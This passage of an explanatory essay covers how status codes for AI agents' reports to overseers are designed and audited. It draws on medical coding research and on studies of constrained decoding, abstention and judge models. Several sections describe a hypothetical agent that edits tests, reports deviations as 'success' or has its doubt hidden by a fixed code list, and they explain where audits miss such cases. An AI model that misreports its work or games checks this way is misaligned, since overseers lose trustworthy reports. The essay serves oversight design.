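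Counting only the explicit codes, the disease appears to be growing fast and killing more than half of its hospital patients, while counting the combinations, the same disease appears to be growing more slowly and killing fewer than a third. The two groups had the same average age, but doctors seem to have used the explicit codes mainly for their sickest patients. Kumar and colleagues cite an American study that compared both approaches with clinical diagnoses and found that explicit codes missed cases while combinations counted far too many.

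An agent will probably use an explicit deviation code in the same way, reporting flagrant cases with the code and borderline ones as "success". The derived version will flag legitimate edits, such as a correction to a test that was wrong. Having both is useful because a task that only one of them flags is a good candidate for a closer look. An overseer who publishes a deviation rate should state which version it is based on.

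### Whether to include "other"

Some cases fit none of the named codes. If the list has no "other" category, the agent must put them under the nearest code, where they look like ordinary members. An "other" category lets the overseer at least count and read them, but the agent may also use it for cases that fit a named code, because that is easier than choosing one.

The best evidence on this comes from death certificates. Researchers who compare causes of death between countries call an underlying cause a "garbage code" when it is of little use to health planners. *Public health utility of cause of death data* lists the main kinds: impossible causes such as senility, vague ones such as cancer of an ill-defined site, symptoms such as back pain, and late steps in the chain such as heart failure. In the United States, 9.9% of deaths recorded under ICD-10 have such a code, according to *Improving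 the usefulness of US mortality data*. Forthun and colleagues put the share in Norway at 22.6% of 248,225 deaths from 2018 to 2023.

Garbage codes differ a good deal in how much information they lose. *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* calls R99, the code for ill-defined and unspecified causes, "effectively useless for public policy", while planners can still learn from a cancer code with a vague site that the patient had cancer. In Italy, *Redistribution of garbage codes to underlying causes of death* counted 33,000 deaths from an unspecified type of stroke and 15,000 from an unspecified type of diabetes in 2017, together a quarter of the country's deaths given garbage codes. Planners can still use those records because they know the general cause of death. So it is better to put a residual category inside each branch of the list, such as "failed, other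 reason", than to have a single "other" for the whole list, because the overseer then still learns that the task failed.

Norway's move from paper to electronic death certificates shows how the form itself can affect the answers. The electronic form displays a menu of suggestions when a doctor starts to enter a diagnosis, and since 2020 it has prompted doctors who enter only an ill-defined cause to be more specific. Garbage codes made up 25.6% of the underlying causes on paper certificates and 20.1% on electronic ones. Most of the improvement over time was in the mildest kinds, such as pneumonia with no organism named. Use of R99 increased, possibly because some deaths that would previously have had no certificate now had one that gave no cause.

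Forthun and colleagues caution that the form may not deserve all the credit, because the switch overlapped with the pandemic and the places that adopted electronic certificates early may have been better at certifying deaths anyway. They also point out that a more specific code is not necessarily more correct. This applies strongly to agents, because a language model asked to be more specific may well do so without any new evidence.

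Finland relies on human review and does much better, with only about 10% garbage codes. Medical examiners review every certificate and send uninformative ones back to the doctor with written instructions. Finland also performs far more forensic autopsies when the cause is unclear, so its doctors often have more evidence. The equivalent for an agent would be a rule that every "other" must include a one-sentence explanation and go to someone who can look at the trace.

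Without such a check, a residual category can grow to hold most cases. In Australia, "unspecified sepsis" grew from 41.4% of sepsis codes in 2002–03 to 52.3% in 2020–21. Kumar and colleagues think this could reflect inconsistent notes or coders who were unsure what the notes meant.

### Whether to include "cannot tell"

"Other" is for cases where the agent knows the facts but no category fits. It doesn't cover cases where the agent doesn't know the facts. For example, an agent may be unable to find out whether its change broke another team's service. If constrained decoding blocks every answer outside the list, and the list has no "cannot tell" option, the agent has to guess.

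Human raters also leave some cases undecided. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026), models and agents sorted pieces of software projects into categories, and all but one of the set-ups allowed "unclear" as an answer so that the models would not have to guess. One task was to decide whether a changed line of code helped fix a bug. Härtel counted 42 of the 212 lines as unclear because fewer than 75% of the human annotators had agreed on a label.

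Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that models can overuse an escape option. They gave three models logic problems whose answers were all true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

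When the researchers removed the option, the models got about 66% of the skipped problems right, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Their usual accuracy was around 79%, so they did tend to skip harder problems, and an overseer could learn something from the skips. All three models were small and fast, and in a separate comparison the effect was weaker in larger ones. But a list with only "success" and "failure" closely resembles the true-or-false case, where the added option did the most damage. A designer who wants to add "cannot tell" to such a list should first run a batch of tasks with known outcomes, both with and without the option.

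It may help to split the escape option in two. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) has models give separate answers for uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model. An overseer would respond to the first by improving the logs and to the second by using a better model or a person. But models are poor at identifying which one applies. When Ling and colleagues asked their models why they had skipped a problem, the models attributed it to the problem itself in at least 94.6% of cases, although every problem had an answer.

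### When two codes are both defensible

Sometimes the rater has all the facts and two codes still fit. Say the agent deleted a test for a feature nobody uses any more. One reviewer may call this a deviation and another routine tidying, and a thoughtful reviewer may say it depends on how one reads the rule. Judge models make most of their mistakes on ambiguous cases like this. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt made 359 of their 406 errors on ambiguous items, where they were only 61.8% accurate, compared with 96.6% overall. Long examples in the prompt raised accuracy on ambiguous items to 66.3%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 93.6% on items that raters nearly agreed about.

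"Error" may be the wrong word when several answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when a form forces raters to pick one. If 100 reviewers must answer "yes" or "no" to whether an agent broke a rule, and they split 50 to 50, half may be sure it did and half sure it didn't. Or all 100 may think both answers are defensible and have picked one at random. The tally is the same in both cases, so analyzing it can't show which happened.

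Guerdan and colleagues prove the general version. A rater's response set is the set of answers the rater finds reasonable. With two options, it can be yes alone, no alone, or both. How common each set is can be estimated from forced choices only if the form has an answer for every set. Adding a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever they find both answers reasonable would meet this condition. The form has to define "maybe", or raters will also use it for "cannot tell".

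That remedy does not work for long lists, because even five codes have 31 possible response sets, too many to offer as separate options on a form. Raters can instead mark every code they find defensible, though this takes more effort. A company that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample, about 100 items in the paper's experiments, and use it to estimate how raters pick one code when they find both defensible.

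Whether human raters give forced choices or response sets can change which judge model looks best. In an experiment on rating toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. When the models were measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small came first. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that selecting a judge by forced choice can produce one that performs up to 31% worse. The people in these datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers simulated a range of possible response sets for them. The 31% loss can therefore occur under some assumptions about human raters, and the typical loss may be smaller.

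Leaving the decision open also lets overseers settle doubtful cases to suit their purpose. An overseer looking for misconduct will want to read every task for which "deviation" was a defensible code, while one deciding whether to withdraw an agent from service may count only the tasks for which no other code was defensible.

### Who may change the list

The overseer is the natural owner of the list. If the agent could invent its own codes, it would in effect be writing free text, and nobody could compare one month with the next. The agent's vendor has an interest in good figures. The overseer should expect revisions to be very disruptive, even when the new list is better.

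The largest example is the American switch from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which is used to record patients' diagnoses. The switch took effect on 1 October 2015 after two delays. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) reviews its effects. Small medical practices reported spending an average of $3,430 per clinician, and one university surgery department spent $390,000 on training. Coders needed 43.7 minutes for each inpatient record in the first month and 40.4 minutes four months later, when their productivity was still about 20% below its level under the old codes.

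Translating old records was also difficult, because 36% of the old diagnosis codes in an Illinois dataset had no straightforward equivalent in the new version. Some disease counts shifted abruptly at the changeover. Among Medicare inpatients, recorded cases of irregular heartbeat fell by 8.9% and those of psychosis rose by 10.9%. Kusnoor and colleagues could not establish whether the switch had done harm or good overall. Many of the cost figures come from surveys whose respondents may have been estimating.

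American death statistics had moved to ICD-10 earlier, in 1999, and researchers prepared for the change by applying the new rules to deaths from 1996. Under the new rules, Alzheimer's disease entered the ten leading causes of those same deaths at eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out. Coding the same cases both ways gives a comparability ratio, the new count divided by the old, which analysts can use to correct later comparisons. For example, recorded maternal deaths rose by 13% between 1998 and 1999, but the rise was no longer statistically significant once researchers adjusted for the ratio.

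An agent's overseer can recode old tasks under a new list with much less work, provided the traces still exist. When "completed with deviation" joins the list, a program or a reviewer can apply all three codes to a sample of last quarter's tasks to show how much of the apparent fall in successes comes from the new code. Every report should also carry the list's version number, since a code can keep its name when its meaning changes, as the Model Context Protocol's "failed" did. Other software needs checking too, since a dashboard that treats everything except "failure" as a success will count "completed with deviation" as a success.

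## Making the agent answer within the list

Even with a finished list, an agent can give an answer that is not on it. A language model writes one token at a time and can respond to a request for a status with a paragraph, an apology or a word it made up. A designer can ask for a code in the prompt, check each reply and try again when it is not on the list, or block every token that would lead to an answer outside the list.

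### Asking, checking and blocking

Asking a model to reply in a set format is easy, but the results vary a great deal. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to solve school mathematics problems and reply in JSON, a text format that puts each value in a named field, as in {"status": "success"}. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 98.6% of the replies had the required format. The common failures were trivial. Some models put the JSON inside the punctuation that marks a block of code, and others wrote out their reasoning before the JSON.

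Checking catches these failures, and a second attempt often fixes them. But *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) points out that a false reply still passes the check if it is on the list. Retrying can also hide the agent's doubt. If the maintenance agent answers "I am not sure this was permitted", the program rejects the reply and asks again until it gets "success" or "failure". Unless someone keeps the rejected replies, the record shows only the last one.

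Blocking, or constrained decoding, makes an off-list reply impossible. At each step, the model gives every token a probability. A separate program tracks the reply so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid one. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and picks the next token from them. In {"status": "success"}, only one continuation is valid at the opening bracket, the quotation marks and the word "status", so the model's probabilities affect the reply only where the value begins.

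The method adds little computing time. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) timed two programs that use it, testing each on five models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4–8 milliseconds and slowed four of the five models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0–4.9 seconds on average to prepare a schema and slowed four of the five by 9–13%.

### What blocking does to the probabilities

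It is easiest to start by treating a whole reply as a single choice. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model would give reply *y* if nothing restricted it, and let *S* be the set of replies on the list. Constrained decoding replaces *p* with

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / *p*(*S*) for *y* in *S*, and 0 for every other reply,

where *p*(*S*) is the total probability that the model gave to replies on the list. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass. They measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the change in each reply's probability:

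KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log₂ [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)].

Every reply on the list has grown by the same factor, 1/*p*(*S*). The logarithm is therefore the same in every term, and since the *q*(*y*) add up to 1, the sum reduces to

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = −log₂ *p*(*S*).

If the model would have stayed on the list anyway, the feasible mass is 1 and the distortion is zero. Each halving of the feasible mass adds one bit of distortion. Of all distributions confined to the list, the decoder's is the closest to the original by this measure, though it can still be far from it.

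Suppose the maintenance agent has edited a test and now has to report. In this invented example, its model would output "I am not sure this was permitted" with probability 0.7, "success" with 0.2 and "failure" with 0.1.

| Reply | No restriction | "Success" and "failure" only | With an "unsure" code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure | 0.70 | impossible | 0.70 |
| Success | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Failure | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
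| Feasible mass | | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Distortion in bits | | 1.74 | 0 |

With two codes, the agent reports "success" two times in three. Many systems always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, and then the agent reports "success" every time. Another agent that had no doubts but favoured "success" two to one would produce the same codes. The overseer can't tell the two agents apart, and the record doesn't show that doubt was the first agent's most likely answer.

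A program that retries until a reply is on the list gets the same result more slowly. It needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts on average, and the reply it accepts is again "success" two times in three. But retrying at least produces rejected replies that someone could save. Constrained decoding produces none, so a company that runs its own model should record the feasible mass beside the code. This figure matters most where the value begins, because a low feasible mass at the opening bracket may mean only that the model was likely to write prose instead.

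### How the wording of a code can attract doubt

The wording of the codes matters because most replies take several tokens, and the decoder checks them one at a time without looking ahead. Suppose the two codes are "done" and "not done", each word is one token, and the model would output "not sure" with probability 0.7, "done" with 0.2 and "not done" with 0.1. The first word is then "not" with probability 0.8, which the decoder allows because it could begin "not done". At the next step the decoder blocks "sure", leaving only "done".

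The agent now reports "not done" 80% of the time, although it is no more or less unsure than in the table, where it mostly reported "success". Reddy and colleagues give the general rule that the decoder divides the probability of each valid reply by the product of the feasible masses along that reply's path, and this product can differ between replies. The distortion in this example is 2.4 bits, compared with 1.74 bits from rescaling whole replies. Researchers have proposed several corrections, but a designer with a short list can avoid most of the problem by choosing codes whose first token does not also begin any other likely reply.

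### What an "unsure" code changes

In the last column of the table, the new code removes the distortion completely because the model moves its whole 0.7 to the new word. A real model may not behave so neatly, because naming the code in the prompt changes *p* itself and can make the model more likely to pick it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) observes this effect, and Ling and colleagues found it with "Unknown".

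The effect can be extreme in small models. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to school science questions that all had answers. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) chose that option for 7% of the questions. One of the experiment's retrained models chose it for 86.5%, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. A trial run is therefore especially important for a model that a company has fine-tuned itself.

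Overseers can also use the option to probe for doubt without adding it to the official list. *Second Guess* (2026) describes a method of asking a multiple-choice question twice, with "I don't know" added to the options the second time, and treating any change of answer as a sign of doubt, even a change from one ordinary answer to another. An overseer could apply this method to a sample of reports.

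### Wrong but valid

Constrained decoding guarantees that software can read a report, but a report can satisfy the schema and still be false. This kind of wrong-but-valid output is worse for oversight than unreadable output, which stops the software and leads someone to investigate.

Ray measured how common such outputs are in three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 small problems in arithmetic, logic, object tracking and similar tasks. Ray prompted the models for JSON in both conditions, and in one the decoder also enforced the format.

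| | JSON by request | JSON by constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong but valid | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of answers that were both correct and usable hardly changed, because broken JSON had already spoiled many of the correct answers in the first condition. Without enforcement, the checking program stopped many wrong answers along with the broken JSON, but with enforcement it stopped none. Anyone monitoring only the validity rate would have seen that rate rise to 100%.

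Ray's other main test is closer to an agent's work. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into instructions for a calendar program. Both conditions produced 100% valid output, but the instructions were right 91.5% of the time when the prompt asked for the format and 48.0% when the format was enforced. Nearly all the extra errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes, and the model produced a valid calendar entry for 180.

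This result is puzzling because, if the replies were already valid without enforcement, a decoder that blocks only invalid tokens would have nothing to block, and the same prompt should produce the same replies. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps the order of the fields or the spacing that the enforcing program accepted. The 43.5-point loss is therefore weak evidence about the effect of blocking itself, but good evidence that enforcement can change the content of reports while every format check still passes. An overseer should test the complete set-up on tasks with known answers before and after turning on enforcement.

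Chavan found that constrained decoding made models of similar size more accurate. Five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters did 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constrained decoding, the share of valid output ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models, and with it, all five reached 100%. The contents also became more accurate, in one model rising from 0.77 to as much as 0.99 out of 1. These results probably differ from Ray's because of the tasks. Copying a price from a receipt takes no reasoning, and the typical mistake was to write the price as text instead of as a number, which constrained decoding prevents.

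Blocking did not correct failures to do what the prompt asked. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model called only the search function under every method, and the schema accepted this because it required just one call. Another model made both calls under constrained decoding and got full marks, but the body of its email was an empty numbered list, "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A schema that required two calls would have forced the smallest model to make a second call, but that call might have been no better than the empty email.

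Larger models also produce output that is valid but wrong. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on filling in forms from 35 PDF documents. For one of the five document types, 90% of the output was valid but only 12.5% passed the check on its contents. The scoring distinguishes omissions, where a model leaves out a value present in the document, from inventions, where it supplies a value and the document has none. A status form can make the two easy to confuse, and a schema that requires a value in every field turns omissions into inventions.

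### Does the prompt or the decoder cost accuracy?

Several groups have investigated why models answer worse in a fixed format. The most thorough comparison, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models that are available only through their developers' services. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, each in JSON and three other formats. For the reasoning tasks, the study compared free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding.

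On the open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy changed little, falling another 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues trace much of the loss to length. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens, and a correct answer was most likely to become wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or longer.

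Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format, and some did better with one on the logic puzzles. These were the small, inexpensive models of their families, so a company that uses a current leading model should not need to worry about the format alone. In one exception, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points when the decoder forced it to answer mathematics problems in XML, an older data format. It had started to fill the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It had no such trouble in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered enforced JSON but not other formats.

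Reddy and colleagues made a similar comparison on the same 500 mathematics problems, using six open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, but attributed the drop in scores to the decoder instead. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Their models were older, which may explain part of the difference, but scoring may explain more. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching kept missing correct mathematical answers when the format changed how they looked, which made the format seem more harmful than it was. They therefore used another model to judge whether two answers were equivalent.

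Scoring also matters to the result of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that constrained decoding did better than free decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same. They tested open-weight models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and counted any reply in the wrong format as wrong, even if a person could have read the answer. Part of the gain therefore comes from correct formatting. One model's score on the school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86.7% when the decoder enforced JSON, though its mathematical ability surely hadn't changed. The strict rule is realistic for a status field, because software will discard a report it can't parse.

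Another part of the gain came from giving the decoder more information about the answer. In one task the models had to join the last letters of four names, and requiring an answer of exactly four letters raised scores by up to 17.4 points. Without this rule, a model might correctly list the letters o, y, a and a, but then write "oya". The rule made it write a fourth letter, and it wrote the right one.

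### Why the findings do not contradict each other

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, blocking can't lower accuracy. The proof holds fixed the prompt and the reasoning that precedes the answer. To redistribute the probability of blocked answers, the decoder divides the probability of the correct answer by feasible masses, none of which is greater than 1, so the correct answer is at least as likely as before.

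The proof assumes that the correct answer is on the list. Whether that is true for the maintenance agent depends on what it should have reported.

| Right report | Chance of the right report, free | With two codes | Chance of a wrong code, free | With two codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Failure | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Not sure | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

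The first two rows agree with the proof, since blocking more than triples the chance of a correct report. But it also more than triples the chance of a wrong one, because the agent can no longer give the reply that would have sent a person to look. The same replies therefore look better to someone measuring accuracy and worse to someone counting wrong-but-valid reports. In the last row, the right report is not on the list, so every report is wrong.

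The other condition, fixed reasoning, explains most of the remaining disagreement. If the format applies from the first token, the model has to reason inside the format or not at all, so its reasoning changes. In Ray's main test, the enforced format had room only for the answer, and accuracy on two-step arithmetic fell from 32.2% to 5.3%.

The task most like an agent picking one status word comes from a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which four models labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the models to those two words changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because they were already using them. When the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The instructions and the enforced list should therefore use exactly the same words. Mismatches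 can easily arise when one team writes the prompt and another maintains the schema.

### When the right answer is to decline

Agents also choose from a fixed list when they pick a tool, and sometimes none of the tools is suitable. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee who led *The Format Tax*) tested how constrained decoding affects whether an agent declines to call a tool. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each received 200 user requests twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without. The requests were in English and in Korean. The enforced list contained the ten tool names and "None", and the prompt told the models to answer "None" if no tool applied, so they could decline in every condition.

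Constrained decoding made the models worse at declining than they were with free answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, and clearly better in none. The worst case was the smallest model in English, which correctly declined 65.0% of the time with free answers and 35.5% under the constraint. The models got better at choosing the right tool in all six combinations. Average accuracy across both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, so an overseer who watched only that average would have approved a change that made some of the agents much more likely to act when they shouldn't.

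The losses are consistent with the proof even though "None" was on the list, because an unconstrained model does not have to begin a refusal with that word. Lee's scoring accepted any reply that contained "None" before the name of a tool, so "The answer is None" counted as declining. If the decoder blocks "The", the model has to choose from the remaining tokens, and the most likely one may be a tool name. This is the "not done" problem in reverse, because the model's doubt is recorded under a code other than the one meant for it. This is probably not the whole explanation, but it fits an exploratory analysis in which the blocked probability predicted lost refusals only above about 0.48. A reasonable first threshold would be to send a report to a person when the feasible mass is below one half.

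Constrained decoding both restricts the words a model can use and ends the reply as soon as the code is complete. Lee also separated these two effects. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping free answers at the end of the first line lowered accuracy in declining by 20.0 points. Adding the list raised it by 19.5, for a total change of −0.5. Across all the tests, the list turned 698 failed refusals into correct ones, and in 545 of those the earlier reply had contained no readable answer. The list mostly made replies readable, and Lee sees no sign that it improved the models' judgment.

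An enforced output format can also stop an agent from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that several models in a working agent system stopped calling tools when the developers enforced a JSON schema on their output, because the schema never allowed the token that opens a tool call. An agent in this state can still fill in a status, but it can't run the tests to find out what the status should be. Enforcement should begin only when the agent has finished its work and is ready to write its report.

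### Reasoning first and coding second

In nearly all of these experiments, it helps to have the model reason in free text first and then choose a code with that text in its context. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of this on their six open-weight models. In the first, the model answered freely and then put its answer into the format in a second call. Compared with the single-pass method, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. In the second, the model used a built-in thinking mode before it wrote the formatted answer, which improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Thinking gave larger gains on average, 9.2 points against 6.8, but the second call worsened results less often.

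This helps because it raises the feasible mass. A model that has just written "the task failed because the tests would not run" already gives "failure" a high probability, so the decoder distorts its output little. When Reddy and colleagues conditioned the constrained step on an unconstrained draft, the average feasible mass of their smallest model rose from 0.46 to 0.82. Average accuracy across six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The method took only about 13% longer for one model with 7 billion parameters.

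The second step can introduce errors. In four of the models, between 73% and 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, and the rest went wrong during formatting. Wrong drafts almost never led to correct final answers. In these tests the model had to write out the steps of a mathematical solution again, and copying a single status word should be much easier. Having an ordinary program do the copying is safer still. In Ray's calendar task, a program that repackaged the model's first answer without changing any value kept the full 91.5% accuracy.

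Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it would normally end its reply, and then the decoder permits only the formatted answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens. A designer who prefers a single JSON form can put a reasoning field before the code field. The model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the code can't have informed the choice and may only justify it.

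None of these methods adds a missing code to the list. If the maintenance agent writes a page of reasoning, concludes that it can't tell whether the edit was permitted, and then has to choose between "success" and "failure", it will still report one of them. Its doubt is now in writing, though, and an overseer can find it if somebody has saved the reasoning.

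## Checking whether the codes are right

To find that doubt, somebody has to compare the record with the code. Hospitals and insurers do this with re-coding audits. A second coder recodes a sample of full records, and the auditor sorts any disagreements with the original codes by type and cause.

### An audit of 445 records

Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, audited a Malaysian teaching hospital that discharged about 31,000 patients in 2023. They drew 445 records at random from four groups of departments. A medical officer and a coding expert chose a main diagnosis code for each patient without seeing the original code, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. Hiding the original code matters because a reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it without checking.

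The hospital's coders chose the same code as the reviewers in 340 records, or 76.4%, below the 90% target set by Malaysia's health ministry. Accuracy differed most between good and bad discharge summaries. When the summary stated the main diagnosis in full, 81% of the codes were right, compared with 40% when it gave only something like "fever" or left the field blank. Coders who finished within three days of discharge were right 79% of the time, against 69% for later codes, though this may be because difficult cases take longer. The coders' education and experience made no clear difference, but there were only four coders, so the audit could hardly have detected one.

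The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked hospital codes in England and, Digital Health reported, similarly named poor source documents as the most common problem.

The Malaysian audit has a weakness that an agent's overseer could easily repeat. Its reviewers worked from the discharge summary, as the coders had. If a doctor had written the wrong main diagnosis there, the coder and the reviewers would have followed it, and the audit would have counted the code as correct. The Toronto delirium study searched whole charts, which is how it found 41 patients with delirium whose summaries didn't contain the word. Checking an agent's status against the agent's own written report can miss errors in the same way, so the auditor needs the trace.

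### Sensitivity, PPV and kappa

The share of correct codes doesn't show which kind of error is more common. To find that out, an auditor needs a reference criterion, which is an independent and fixed test of the underlying fact. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza* (Wabe, Li and colleagues, 2021) used an unusually good one, comparing the codes of 16,439 patients at seven Australian hospitals with the results of laboratory tests for the virus.

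| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza code | 2,381 | 146 | 2,527 |
| No influenza code | 378 | 13,534 | 13,912 |
| **Total** | **2,759** | **13,680** | **16,439** |

Sensitivity comes from the first column. Of the 2,759 patients with the virus, 2,381 received the code, which is 86.3%. PPV comes from the first row, where 2,381 of the 2,527 codes were right, or 94.2%. So the coders missed about one case in seven, while about one code in seventeen was false. (The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 93.1%, but that figure covers only patients whose results arrived before they left hospital.)

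The two kinds of error partly cancel in the totals. The code was wrong for 524 patients, yet the hospitals' count of influenza cases was too low by only 232, or 8%. Payment errors can also cancel. According to Digital Health, the mistakes the Audit Commission found added up to about £3.5 million, but at most hospitals the overpayments and underpayments nearly balanced. An overseer's monthly totals may therefore look right even when many of the codes are wrong.

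Codes and tests agreed for 96.8% of the patients, which sounds better than it is. Most patients did not have influenza, so a coder who never used the code at all would have agreed with the laboratory 83.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the coder had handed out the same number of codes at random. Chance agreement is the share of patients who would get both a code and a positive test, plus the share who would get neither:

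*p*ₑ = 0.154 × 0.168 + 0.846 × 0.832 = 0.730.

Kappa is therefore (0.968 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730), or 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the delirium study, codes and charts agreed for 93% of patients, almost as often as in the influenza study, but kappa is only 0.59. The coders missed more than half the delirium cases, but the many patients without delirium kept the raw agreement high.

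A bad list of codes can still score well on all three measures. In the maintenance example, suppose an auditor treats "success" as the code for "completed properly". Its sensitivity is 100%, because all 800 such tasks received it. Its PPV is 800 in 860, or 93%, and kappa is 0.79. These figures would satisfy most hospitals. But the auditor has to measure sensitivity for the cases that worry the overseer, and it is zero for the 60 tasks with a weakened test or an unrequested side effect.

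Sensitivity is also more work to measure. An auditor can estimate PPV by opening only the records that have the code, but has to search the other records too to estimate sensitivity. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies of diagnosis codes, of which 89% measured PPV and 70% measured sensitivity. An overseer who opens only the traces marked "failure" is in effect measuring the PPV of "failure" and will learn nothing about failures reported as successes.

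### Why some facts code better than others

In the middle half of the studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed, sensitivity ranged from 44.0% to 91.4% and PPV from 59.4% to 91.1%. Accuracy also varied widely in the older British review by Burns and colleagues, with a median of 83.2% and a range from 50.5% to 97.8%, as cited by Azzeri and colleagues. Because results vary this much, an average for medical coding as a whole is little use to anyone relying on a particular code.

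Part of the variation comes from the kind of fact. For cancers, the middle half of the sensitivity figures lay between 70.4% and 99.9%, perhaps because a laboratory usually confirms the diagnosis. For infectious diseases the range was 29.0% to 82.5%. Influenza did better than most infections, but only if the coder could see the test result:

| Test result arrived | Patients with influenza | Received the code | Sensitivity |
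|---|---|---|---|
| Before discharge | 2,450 | 2,280 | 93.1% |
| After discharge | 309 | 101 | 32.7% |

The virus and the laboratory were the same for both groups. After Wabe and colleagues adjusted for age, length of stay, hospital and several other factors, the odds of a correct code were about 15 times higher when the result arrived before discharge. Speed seemed to matter even among these results. Patients who had a rapid test, which typically took 3.6 hours, received the code 96.6% of the time, compared with 87.0% for those whose test typically took more than a day. The study left out patients who had an influenza code but no test, so it can't show how accurate the code is when a doctor relies on symptoms alone.

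Delirium has no such test. Somebody has to notice that a patient is confused, recognise the condition and write down its name, because coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a description. Chuen and colleagues found the word "delirium" somewhere in the chart outside the discharge summary in 98 of the 108 delirium cases, so a doctor had usually made the diagnosis.

In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, Januel, Luthi and colleagues (2011) had two research nurses search 3,499 charts from three Swiss hospitals for 36 conditions that patients often have alongside their main illness. In the last year of the study, codes recorded 76.5% of the cases of high blood pressure, 36.6% of kidney failure and 5.1% of anaemia from blood loss. Blood tests can reveal the last two, but a doctor still has to interpret the results and name the condition,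 and the coder has to consider it worth recording. When the codes for high blood pressure and kidney failure did appear, they were right more than 90% of the time.

A program can check some facts about an agent's work as objectively as a laboratory test. For example, it can run the original tests on the maintenance agent's code or list every file that changed. Other facts, such as whether anyone wanted a change or whether permission was unclear, are more like delirium, because somebody has to notice the problem and describe it. An overseer should therefore expect the code for "stopped because permission was unclear" to miss more cases than a code for a failed test, even if the agent tries equally hard with both.

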